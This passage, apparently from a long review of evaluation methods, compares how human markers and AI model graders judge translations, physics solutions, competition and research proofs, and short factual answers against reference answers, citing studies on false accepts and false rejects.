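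Both studies are therefore mainly about whether right answers lose marks for differing from the reference. The bias that Fomicheva and Specia describe as strong looks modest at most, even on sentences chosen to bring it out. Neither study tested translations that copied the reference closely except for one fatal change, so they give little evidence on whether people would catch such a change.

### Marking against the source

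Even a completely fair judge can go wrong with only a reference. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The sentence doesn't make clear whose proposal it was, but the translator who writes the reference may have to choose one reading, or may do so out of habit. A judge who sees only that reference will then mark down anyone who chose the other reading or kept the ambiguity. Gain and colleagues argue that judges should decide by the source and use the reference only as an aid. The equivalent for other tests is to mark an answer against the question and use the reference as one example of a good reply.

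Seeing the source may not change the average mark by much. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025), four professional translators rated Portuguese translations first without the English source and then, a week later, with it. The average rating for a single translation system was 3.7 without the source and 3.8 with it. The translators had no reference translation, so the study doesn't test reference bias.

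But it does show that readers can miss errors when they have nothing to compare the text against. One translator marked 6 errors in the single-system texts before seeing the source and 17 afterwards. Picinini and Castilho counted 333 errors and found that readers could spot 325 of them from the translation alone. Six of the other eight were major, so the errors that fluent text conceals seem to be few but often serious.

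### Reading correct thinking into an answer

Research on physics teaching is more relevant to false accepts. For *Grading student problem solutions* (2004), Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues interviewed university teachers of introductory physics about how they grade. The teachers wanted to see students' reasoning, but they were reluctant to take points off a solution that might be correct, and tended to assume that students had reasoned correctly even when they hadn't written the reasoning down.

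Graduate teaching assistants, who do much of the marking in American universities, have the same habit. In *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021), they marked two solutions to a physics problem. One explained its reasoning, which revealed mistakes that cancelled each other out. The other gave very little reasoning and may have hidden mistakes in the physics. The assistants gave the second solution a higher score, taking points off for visible mistakes but not for the possibility of hidden ones.

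Graders can give points for missing explanations even when they have a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric in *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (2017) awarded points for describing the problem and explaining the reasoning. The assistants gave some of those points to a brief solution that had a correct final answer but no such explanation. Many said that a correct answer had been enough for full marks throughout their own education. Their marking hardly changed after class discussions and a semester of teaching.

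These markers pay close attention to the final answer, so Candidate A in the disease example, which answered 95%, probably wouldn't have fooled them. They would be more likely to pass a solution that reaches 17% through faulty reasoning, which is a real risk with AI models. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) took problems with a checkable final answer and also required a valid proof. This requirement lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8%, but it lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

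The physics studies compare different solutions, or the same markers at different times, so they don't show whether an answer key makes this habit better or worse. A key could plausibly make it worse, because it confirms the final answer and supplies the missing steps, which a marker can then read into the gaps. To test this, a researcher would have to give markers the same flawed solutions with and without a key.

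Caltech's *Grading Best Practices* sensibly advises teaching assistants to work through the problem before looking at the solution key. A marker who has done so knows where the difficult step is and may have found a different valid method. But this takes time, and for a hard enough problem it isn't possible.

### Judging Olympiad proofs with a reference

Proofs are a good test of careful marking because a single bad step can invalidate a long, otherwise correct argument. In one proof from the Open Proof Corpus, the model DeepSeek R1 needed to show that a certain sum is at least 2. It showed that the sum is at least 3 − T/3 and that T is at least 3, then concluded that the sum is at least 2. The argument looks normal except that one inequality points the wrong way. If T is at least 3, then 3 − T/3 is at *most* 2, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

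The corpus has 5,062 AI-written proofs for 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Thirteen judges marked the proofs over four weeks. All had competed in the Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it.

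The official solution saves the judges from solving each problem themselves, which could take hours. But it could also draw them towards the official method, or mislead them if it is wrong. As a partial safeguard, the judges could report faulty problems or solutions, and Dekoninck and colleagues used these reports to remove bad items.

Judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. Having to name the flaw makes it harder to fail a proof just because it looks unfamiliar. The justification also helps a coordinator find out why two judges disagreed. Judges could abstain if a proof was outside their expertise or too convoluted to follow, which is better than passing it because it looks professional. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of the proofs.

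The instructions required judges to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in a competition, so a small calculation slip or an easy missing case doesn't fail it. This protects against false rejects. To guard against false accepts, judges had to fail any proof that calls a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious. The models had instructions not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that a model that skipped a step couldn't derive it. The physics markers did the opposite and gave students credit for steps they hadn't written.

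After grading several hundred proofs, the judges also got summaries by another model, o4-mini, which listed possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges said the summaries helped them find errors. To check whether the summaries also swayed them, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

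About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If 43% of these proofs were correct, as in the whole corpus, chance alone would give about 51% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.80. This agreement is high for such difficult material, and Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from it that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. At that rate, more than 200 of the proofs that only one judge marked would have wrong labels.

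The true error rate is probably above 5%, because the estimate assumes that the two judges make mistakes independently, and they probably don't. A subtle error is hard for everyone to see, and the judges had the same official solution and often the same list of possible gaps. When both miss an error, the estimate counts this as agreement.

Most of the disagreements the coordinator reviewed arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that clearer instructions couldn't have prevented these disagreements. Because the judges had the official solution whenever one existed, this is the best evidence here that expert judges with a reference still accept flawed proofs. It doesn't show that the reference caused these mistakes, since nobody graded the same proofs without it.

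### Refereeing research mathematics

In research mathematics, a grader may need years of specialist knowledge just to follow an answer. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems problems whose solutions they have found but not yet published. The organisers didn't formally grade the AI systems' solutions to the first batch, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some were nearly impossible to check.

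*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 specialists refereed 39 solutions to ten problems by four AI systems. Another specialist had already checked each human solution for errors. At least two referees, and often three, read each AI solution, which was labelled with a random animal name so they couldn't favour a system they liked. They could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgment. An editorial board then combined their reports into one verdict.

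Referees chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. To decide between minor and major revisions, a referee had to consider whether a mathematician in the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. This is a direct test of whether an error is decisive, regardless of the rest of the solution.

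Referees could not grade a correct and comprehensible solution lower than "minor revisions" for bad writing or poor citations. One solution to a topology problem was far too long and relied on the word "admissible" without defining it. The referees agreed that it wasn't fit to publish, but it passed because its mathematics was correct. They rejected a solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence), which they found lucid and readable, because it replaced the crucial step with a vague paragraph and some irrelevant citations.

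The referees often found that the AI systems worked out routine steps in great detail and skimmed over the hardest ones. One solution to a geometry problem cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper doesn't contain this theorem, which was almost exactly what the system had to prove. Another solution, about a random equation, depended entirely on a result that holds "almost everywhere" but that the system cited as holding "everywhere". All three referees recommended rejecting it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

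Specialists can also recognise a correct answer that is unlike the reference. For the same random equation, another system found a proof that differed from the human one, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. The mathematicians who set the problem had noted beforehand that the equation was too irregular for several standard methods, including one that uses Girsanov's theorem. The successful proof used the theorem in another way, after establishing an estimate that made this possible. A marker who relied on those notes without understanding the subject might well have failed the proof.

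On a combinatorics problem, three systems each gave a different answer from the human one, and all three passed. On a probability problem, the human authors described their main idea as a link to a known conjecture. The only solution that passed didn't make that link, but it proved the required inequality for some values that the human argument doesn't cover. A marking scheme that reserved most of its points for that link would have given this solution too little credit.

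It isn't clear how much the referees relied on the human solutions. The published method doesn't mention giving the referees these solutions, but many of their reports compare the AI solutions with them. One referee, apparently the mathematician who had set the problem, complained that a solution had reused his work without citing it. So the grading was probably not blind in general, and we can't tell from the results what the referees would have done without a reference.

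Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Abouzaid and colleagues don't estimate how often the referees missed an error, and a later reader would have to find any error in a solution that passed. They have published the solutions and the referees' reports so that other mathematicians can check them.

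## How model graders judge short factual answers

When an answer is a name, a number or a sentence or two, the grader only has to decide whether it means the same as the reference. Recent model graders accept few wrong short answers. They reject correct ones much more often, mostly because the reference leaves out an answer that is also correct.

### The prompt and the verdict

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a typical prompt. It gives the grader the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. The grader must ignore the candidate's reasoning and judge only whether its final answer means the same as the reference, given what the question asked. The grader must not use outside knowledge, and must end its response with "True" or "False".

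This comparison doesn't seem to need much reasoning. When they let Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models of many sizes reason before the verdict, accuracy didn't improve, and it levelled off at around 10 billion parameters. A model with only 210 million parameters, which they trained on about a million graded examples, did as well as the best of these graders. (They measured accuracy against the verdicts of a larger model.)

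Removing the question from the small model's input hardly changed its accuracy on multiple-choice and maths problems, but on questions about a passage, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. How precise an answer has to be often depends on the question. For example, "1912" is enough for a question about the year, but not for one about the full date.

Some prompts allow a third verdict, "cannot judge", for cases that the grader can't decide. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that 79% to 89% of the answers that four model graders declined to judge were right. Each grader declined to judge only 9 to 28 answers, but this is still a good reason not to count "cannot judge" as a fail.

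### Partial, hedged and over-long answers

In many cases it is unclear whether an answer "means the same" as the reference, so a tester needs rules for them. The table compares the rules in *Judging the Judges* with those in FactForm, a grader that Feng and colleagues built. FactForm has a model fill in a short form about each answer, and a program turns the entries into a score from 0 to 1.

| Answer | *Judging the Judges* | FactForm |
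|---|---|---|
| Less precise than the reference ("December" for "December 20") | Wrong | Independent facts decide; 0.85 if they don't settle it |
| Only some of the items asked for | Wrong | Independent facts decide; 0.6 if they don't settle it |
| More precise, or with extra true details | Right | Right |
| Right, but with a false detail added | Wrong | Loses three quarters of its credit if the detail is about the thing asked, otherwise no penalty |
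| Right, but wrapped in a long or polite reply | Right | Right |
| Several possible answers with no choice among them | Wrong | 0.25 |

FactForm treats a reply that expresses doubt but settles on one answer as a single answer. Replying "17% or 95%" to the disease question is different, because the reply includes the right number but leaves the reader to choose. People may be more forgiving of such replies. About 2% of the answers in Feng and colleagues' test were of this kind, and human annotators judged 69% of them correct.

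The two sets of rules also treat false details differently. If a question asks only for a date, an answer with the right date but the wrong city fails under the first set and passes under the second. Either rule is defensible, but the human markers and the model grader need to use the same one, or a difference in rules will look like a grading error.

### What the best judges missed in 2024

This problem affects one of the main results in *Judging the Judges*. The researchers had model graders mark nine models' answers to 400 quiz questions. They also hand-sorted the mistakes in 900 answers from one weak model by type, then checked how many mistakes of each type two of the best graders caught. They illustrate the types with a question asking for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

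| Type of mistake | Example | Caught by GPT-4 Turbo | Caught by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | Henry VII, James I, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many names | All five, plus James I | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few names | Henry VII, Edward VI, Mary I and James I | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Under-specified | Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary and Elizabeth | 33.9% | 23.3% |
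| Other | An apology for not knowing the answer | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The under-specified answer names all five monarchs and leaves out only three of the numerals. The Tudors had one King Edward, one Queen Mary and one Queen Elizabeth, so the answer is clear, and many teachers would give it full marks. The human markers failed such answers because their guidelines required it. The main prompt for the graders had no such instruction, so the graders' low scores probably reflect this difference in rules as well as real oversights.

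A better example of a missed error is a grader accepting "December" when the reference answer is "December 20". Everything in the candidate answer matches the reference, but it omits the day, which is part of the answer. A grader that accepts it may well be rewarding similarity to the reference, but the figures don't separate cases like this from cases like the Tudor one.

The graders' success with wrong names isn't strong evidence that they can reject wrong answers that resemble the reference. A wrong name usually has nothing in common with the right one, as when a model answered "David Hockney" and the reference was "Peter Blake". A list with four right names out of five is a harder test, but the study doesn't report results for such lists separately. The figures for "too few names" and "other" are all multiples of 20%, so they probably come from only a few answers.

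Some grading errors were unrelated to how closely an answer resembled the reference. When every question was answered with just "Yes" or "Sure", several graders, notably Llama-2 70B, marked many of the answers correct. The researchers guess that these graders were judging one of the reference answers instead. Some graders also marked exact copies of a reference answer wrong. Llama-2 7B changed its verdict on "Granite City", a nickname for Aberdeen, when the accepted answers appeared in a different order.

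### From counts to rates

To tell whether a grader is too generous or too strict, a tester needs the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. Raw error counts also depend on how many right and wrong answers the sample contains.

*Judging the Judges* doesn't report these two rates directly, but it gives enough to calculate them. It treats a grader as giving the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guessing, with probability P₊ of saying "correct". Its estimates for GPT-4 Turbo are 0.87 and 0.69, which gives:

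wrong answers accepted = (1 − P_c) × P₊ = 0.13 × 0.69 ≈ 9%

right answers rejected = (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊) = 0.13 × 0.31 ≈ 4%

GPT-4 Turbo misjudged wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones. Because about 70% of the answers were right, the two kinds of error were almost equal in number. GPT-4 Turbo gave seven of the nine models slightly lower scores than the humans did, so it would have seemed strict to anyone who looked only at those scores.

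*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern with questions about South Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o compared its own answers, usually a few sentences long, with official replies from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers also marked the answers, with access to the official replies and the relevant laws, and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88).

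GPT-4o was too strict when it graded its own answers. It rejected 15.0% of the answers that humans considered right and accepted 3.2% of those they considered wrong, so its false reject rate was less than five times its false accept rate. Because humans considered 72.0% of the answers right and only 28.0% wrong, the gap in counts was larger. False rejects made up 10.8% of all answers and false accepts 0.9%, a ratio of twelve to one.

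Feng and colleagues found an even larger gap. While developing FactForm, they had a yes-or-no grader mark 624 answers using only the references, and it made 5 false accepts and 66 false rejects. They don't say how many of the 624 answers were right, so these counts can't be converted into false-accept and false-reject rates.

A later test by Feng and colleagues used 998 answers that five older systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had given to quiz and search questions. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the reference answers, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 998.

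| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, *Judging the Judges* | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3 70B, *Judging the Judges* | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, Chae and colleagues | 3% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a yes-or-no verdict, Feng and colleagues | 3% | 20% |

Graders may have become stricter since 2024, but the studies also defined a right answer differently. In *Judging the Judges*, the humans marked against the references, so if a reference was incomplete, the human and the model could both reject a right answer without the study counting an error. Feng and colleagues' annotators judged answers by the facts, which exposes such cases. Chae and colleagues' prompt also required more than equivalence, since an answer had to be "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply.

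### Where the false rejects come from

In Feng and colleagues' test, most of the strictness seems to come from the references. The 998 answers already had labels for whether they agreed with the references, and about 30% of those labelled as disagreeing were factually right. A grader that reproduced these labels perfectly would reject about 22% of the right answers. DeepSeek rejected a similar share, 20%.

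One system answered that the largest city in Ohio is Columbus. This is correct, but the references give Cleveland, which used to be the largest. Another system answered that Dame Edna Everage comes from Melbourne, while the references accept only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. When DeepSeek graded these answers, it rejected both. Reading the references more carefully wouldn't have helped with the first, because the reference answer is out of date.

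The rate of false rejects depends as much on the references as on the grader. The 20% is probably higher than a tester would usually see, because Feng and colleagues deliberately chose a sample in which half the answers disagreed with the references. In their pilot study, the yes-or-no grader's two error rates averaged 4.6%, compared with 11.2% in the later test.

Extra detail caused many of the false rejects in the fire-safety study. The official replies were often brief, and GPT-4o tended to penalise answers that were more specific. The usual rule is not to penalise extra information, but the prompt didn't state it.

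False rejects can also affect decisions that depend on the grades. In their pilot study, Feng and colleagues graded answers by string matching and used the grades to choose between ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. On the test answers, string matching rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Because all its errors were false rejects, adjustments that lowered the model's confidence looked better.

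If a user had then accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the adjustments would have removed 57 more right answers per 100, but only 8 more wrong ones. In a second experiment, the adjustments again did worse when scored against human labels, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### What the remaining disagreements look like

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give the best breakdown of the disagreements that remain between human annotators and a model grader when the references are mostly adequate. They found 80 disagreements in 3,212 answers and sorted them by cause, but not by whether the annotators or the grader had been more lenient.

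| Cause of the disagreement | Share of the 80 cases |
|---|---|
| The answer was ambiguous and either verdict was reasonable | 33% |
| A long answer contained several valid steps or partial answers | 22% |
| The human misread something | 19% |
| The model misread something | 17% |
| The candidate and the reference were close in meaning but not the same | 9% |

Resemblance is most likely to have outweighed content when the answer was close in meaning to the reference, provided that the model was the one that passed it. The same may have happened with long answers, if the grader noticed the reference's answer among the intermediate steps and overlooked a different conclusion. Ambiguous answers and misreadings are different problems, and misreadings by humans aren't grader errors.

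Even if every answer with a close meaning and every long answer was wrongly accepted because it resembled the reference, that would be about 25 answers, or 0.8% of the sample. The share may be larger on other material, such as RUMBA, where both graders erred mainly by misjudging the reference's key meaning.

The few false accepts in the fire-safety study fit the pattern better. Chae and colleagues report that GPT-4o passed generic answers that lacked a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense. These answers had the gist of the official reply but not the detail that made it useful. In the Columbus case, the grader made the opposite error and rejected a correct answer because it didn't match the reference.

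Feng and colleagues also tested BEM and PEDANTS, two older, small models trained to recognise equivalent answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, BEM gave wrong answers an average score of 0.40 and PEDANTS gave them 0.32, while DeepSeek's average was 0.03 on the same material. The wrong answers were therefore not especially hard to detect, but the averages don't show whether the smaller models scored them higher because they resembled the reference answers.

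None of these studies selected answers that copy the reference except for one decisive error. Such near-copies are probably rare in ordinary quizzes, because a wrong name or date tends to look different from the right one. A low rate of false accepts on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how a grader would handle near-copies.

### Trusting a match and checking the rest

A grader is much more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. In the fire-safety study, fewer than 2% of the answers that GPT-4o accepted were wrong, but 28% of those it rejected were right. For DeepSeek in Feng and colleagues' test, the figures were about 2% and 27%. It therefore makes sense to trust a clear match and spend any extra effort checking the answers that don't match.

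FactForm first has a model search Wikipedia and write a short note of the facts that answer the question. The search uses only the question, so the candidate answer can't influence what it finds, and the same note can be used to grade every answer to that question. The grader then compares the candidate with the reference answers and gives full credit for a match without using the note. If there is no match, the grader checks the candidate against the note, and it uses its own knowledge only if the note doesn't settle the matter. This order limits the damage when a grader overrules references that conflict with its own knowledge.

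An answer that matches the reference can still contain a false statement about the thing asked, so FactForm checks for that separately. The grader's overall estimate of whether the answer is right counts for 10% of the final score.

In the test, 55% of the answers matched a reference, and 98% of these were correct. Of the answers that didn't match, 81% were correct when the note supported them and 9% when it contradicted them. FactForm's average error on correct answers was 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the yes-or-no grader. But its average error on wrong answers was higher, at 0.07 compared with 0.03, so a tester who is mainly worried about accepting wrong answers might prefer the yes-or-no grader.

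When Feng and colleagues gave the same note of facts to the yes-or-no grader, it accepted fewer than 1% of wrong answers but still rejected 18% of right ones. FactForm without the note rejected fewer right answers, with an average error of 0.12 on them. Much of FactForm's improvement therefore seems to come from the order of its checks, which lets the grader credit an answer that the references don't contain.

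FactForm's advantage may also depend on the model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the two error rates averaged 7.1% for FactForm and about 5% for the simpler graders, on the answers that all of them scored. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support FactForm. The simpler method was also more accurate in the pilot study, and it costs about a quarter as much. Where the references are complete and current, a tester has little reason to add the extra step.

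Where they aren't, a person should look at the answers that the fact check rescues, meaning those it accepts even though they don't match the reference. FactForm accepted 9 as the number for a gale on the Beaufort wind scale, although the reference correctly gave 8, because its note loosely described a gale as covering both. Nearly one in five of the answers rescued by a note was wrong, but rescued answers made up only 7% of the total, so checking them by hand is feasible. If a rescued answer turns out to be right, the tester can add it to the references.

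## How model graders judge long answers and proofs

Unlike a short answer, which is usually right or wrong as a whole, a long answer can be right in most of its parts and still fail, because the parts depend on one another. Suppose Candidate A in the disease example had written a full page that names Bayes' theorem, explains sensitivity and specificity, sets up the fraction, works it out and advises the patient. The only mistake is that the fraction leaves out the prevalence. A grader that gives one point for each of the five parts might score the answer 4 out of 5, even though its result would still be 95% instead of 17%.

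The grader of a long answer has to find the false step among many sound ones, then decide how much of the rest still holds. Mathematics is well suited to studying both tasks because experts can usually agree on which step is false.

### Scoring proofs from 0 to 7

Wenjie Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested model graders on 435 proofs. Three models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the proofs for 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Experts with experience of such competitions scored every proof from 0 to 7. Two experts independently scored 41% of the proofs. Their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time, and they discussed differences of more than a point until they agreed.

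Each problem had a reference solution, from which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme. Unlike the solution, the scheme gives the points each part is worth. One problem, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial must have a root that isn't a real number. Its scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are both zero, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. A solution with a flawed final proof can get at most 5 points, and one that stops after the counting argument can get at most 3.

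Six models then graded the proofs with the reference solution, the marking scheme, both or neither. The table gives their average error in points and, in brackets, how far they scored too high (+) or too low (−) on average.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
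| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Without guidance, every grader was too generous, and o3 was most generous to the worst proofs. It gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. As with the physics answers, guidance mainly helped graders withhold credit.

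One example is a 2022 Putnam problem about sums of random steps. Each step has a fixed size and goes up or down with the same probability *p*, or doesn't happen at all. The task is to find the values of *p* for which zero is always the most likely total. o3's proof relied on log-concavity, which means that each probability in a list, squared, is at least the product of its two neighbours. This fails once a step is larger than 1. After a single step of size 2, the total can be 0 or 2 but never 1, so the probability of 1 is zero, and zero squared is less than the product of the positive probabilities of 0 and 2. Grading without guidance, o3 called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With the reference and the marking scheme, it found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point.

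The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference did. DeepSeek-R1 hardly improved with the reference but more than halved its error with the scheme. Some of this advantage comes from the study's design, because the experts had used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes from the same prompt, o3's error with both the reference and a scheme rose from 0.96 to 1.16. Its error with the reference alone was 1.33, so about half of the improvement from adding the original scheme seems to come from using the same scheme as the experts.

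The last two columns show that adding the reference solution to the marking scheme made all six graders more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average, which Ma and colleagues don't discuss. This improved o3, which had been too harsh, but made the other five slightly less accurate. A grader with the full solution may find more in the candidate answer that seems to match, or it may recognise more steps that deserve credit. The changes in average error are small compared with their uncertainty, so they justify an experiment on reference bias but don't yet establish it.

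The best grader, ProofGrader, is o3 with both kinds of guidance. It grades each proof five times and takes the median, which gives an average error of 0.93. Ma and colleagues also tested it by having it choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs it chose scored 4.14 points on average, compared with 4.62 for a perfect chooser and 2.48 for a version of o3 that could only pass or fail a proof.

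### Proofs that look complete

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of the 435 proofs (about 47) more than a point too high and 12.2% (about 53) more than a point too low. Before any discussion, the experts differed by more than a point on 12.5% of the proofs that two of them scored.

The two rates are probably less balanced than they look. A proof that deserves 0 or 1 can't lose more than a point, and the proofs averaged only about 2.4 out of 7, so under-crediting must be more common than 12.2% among proofs with enough points to lose. Both rates also depend on which models wrote the proofs. On proofs by two much weaker models, about 70% of which deserved a 0, ProofGrader's average error was only 0.43.

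Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs that ProofGrader had badly misjudged, looking for common causes. They call one of these causes "appearance-of-completeness". A proof gets a high score because it has the sections, lemmas and final condition that the marking scheme lists, even though its central claim is false.

One example is o3's solution to the second problem of the 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad, which involves a condition on pairs of numbers. The solution begins with several correct manipulations, but then rewrites the condition incorrectly and wrongly concludes that a whole range of pairs always satisfies it. A marker who follows the marking scheme will find something to credit under most headings, and the later steps may follow properly from the earlier ones. To see that the argument fails, the marker has to check whether the rewritten condition still means the same as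 the original, and the scheme doesn't include that check.

The model that wrote the solution hadn't seen the marking scheme. But anyone who seriously attempts a competition problem is likely to try the same reduction and aim for the same lemmas as the official solution, so we should expect both good and bad attempts to have a similar structure.

Two other causes are closely related. First, ProofGrader sometimes treated a false claim as a true one that lacked justification. DeepSeek-R1's solution to a 2024 problem depends on the claim that a certain function is never negative. Simple counterexamples disprove this and invalidate the whole argument, but ProofGrader tended to give partial credit in such cases. Second, it gave too much weight to sophisticated techniques. Gemini's solution to a 2023 problem builds an elaborate argument around a "height function" without checking that certain paths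 don't cross, which the proof requires.

This is the clearest description so far of a grader rewarding resemblance and missing a decisive error, but it is based on reading rather than an experiment. Ma and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 proofs had each fault, and they didn't test whether the score fell when the same false claim appeared in a proof with a different structure. The 10.8% rate covers over-crediting for any reason.

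Under-crediting had different causes. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 began with incorrect equations, started again and reached a valid solution. A human marker would grade the final argument, but ProofGrader marked it down for the false start. Elsewhere, ProofGrader deducted points twice for one mistake, first because later steps no longer met the marking scheme's criteria and again as a general deduction for a major error. In a geometry solution, o3 mislabelled one point, and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on it as unproven. None of the under-crediting happened because a proof took an unfamiliar route.

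A grader may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model it is grading. With both kinds of guidance, Gemini scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average but o3's proofs 0.09 too low. However, o3 scored its own proofs 0.37 too low, so models don't always overrate their own work.

### Students' work is harder to grade than models' work

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared grading on two kinds of solution to the same 14 problems, which covered topics such as trigonometry and sequences. It used 224 answers that high-school students had written in exams, 16 for each problem, and another 224 written by a range of mostly small language models told to act as students. Experts marked both sets by the same process to provide the true scores.

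Four newer models graded all the solutions. Each was given the problem and a reference answer that shows how many points a student has earned by each step, and had to reason before giving a score. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared difference in points, which counts large mistakes heavily) and the share of scores that were at least two points off.

| Grader | Squared error, students | Squared error, models | Two or more points off, students | Two or more points off, models |
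|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Gemini's typical error was about 1.7 points on students' work (the square root of 2.96), compared with 1.1 on models' work. The experts' scores were fairly consistent. When a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions without seeing the first scores, 82% of the scores were identical and none differed by two points or more.

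Mao and colleagues suggest that students make mistakes to which language models assign low probability. In passages containing an error, a small model gave the next step an average probability of 0.11 when a student had written it and 0.33 when a model had. Untidy presentation doesn't seem to be the main reason student solutions are graded badly. After a model rewrote 72 badly graded solutions in textbook style, Gemini was still at least two points off on 89% of them. However, the students' answers went through handwriting recognition and correction by a model, which may have left distortions that the models' answers didn't have.

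The lower error on models' solutions is the relevant figure for someone testing AI models. But a grader that has been shown to be accurate only on those solutions may be much less accurate on solutions written by people.

A person also sorted the 64 student solutions on which Gemini was at least two points off, by correcting a model's initial classification. In 26 cases, the disagreement was over how many points to deduct for a calculation or copying mistake. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved skipped or badly presented steps. None of the disagreements was about a valid method that the reference lacked.

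### Missing an error and misjudging its cost

Mao and colleagues describe four of these cases in detail. Gemini gave scores that were far too high in all four, including two in which it had correctly named the main error.

One student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find its value at zero, its period and the intervals where it increases, and prove an inequality. The student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini labeled this a "Major Error" and gave the correct expression. It then gave full credit for the value at zero and the period, which are the same for both functions, and partial credit for most of the rest because the reasoning was consistent with the wrong function. Its feedback also pointed out that the two functions have the same minimum on the relevant interval by coincidence. Gemini gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2.

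In the other case, a student had to find the starting value *t* for which a sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. The student worked out the first three terms and found that *t* must be 1. This rules out other values but doesn't prove that the pattern continues past the third term. The student then left out a term when adding up a related sequence, so the resulting formula gives 0 for the first sum instead of 2. Gemini noted both faults, took off 1 point for the missing proof and 3 for the sum, and gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

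In the Putnam example, by contrast, o3 without guidance didn't detect the flaw, whereas Gemini detected these errors but gave them too little weight. Both failures give a wrong answer a high mark, so a tester who looks only at scores can't tell them apart. The grader's explanation usually shows which one occurred.

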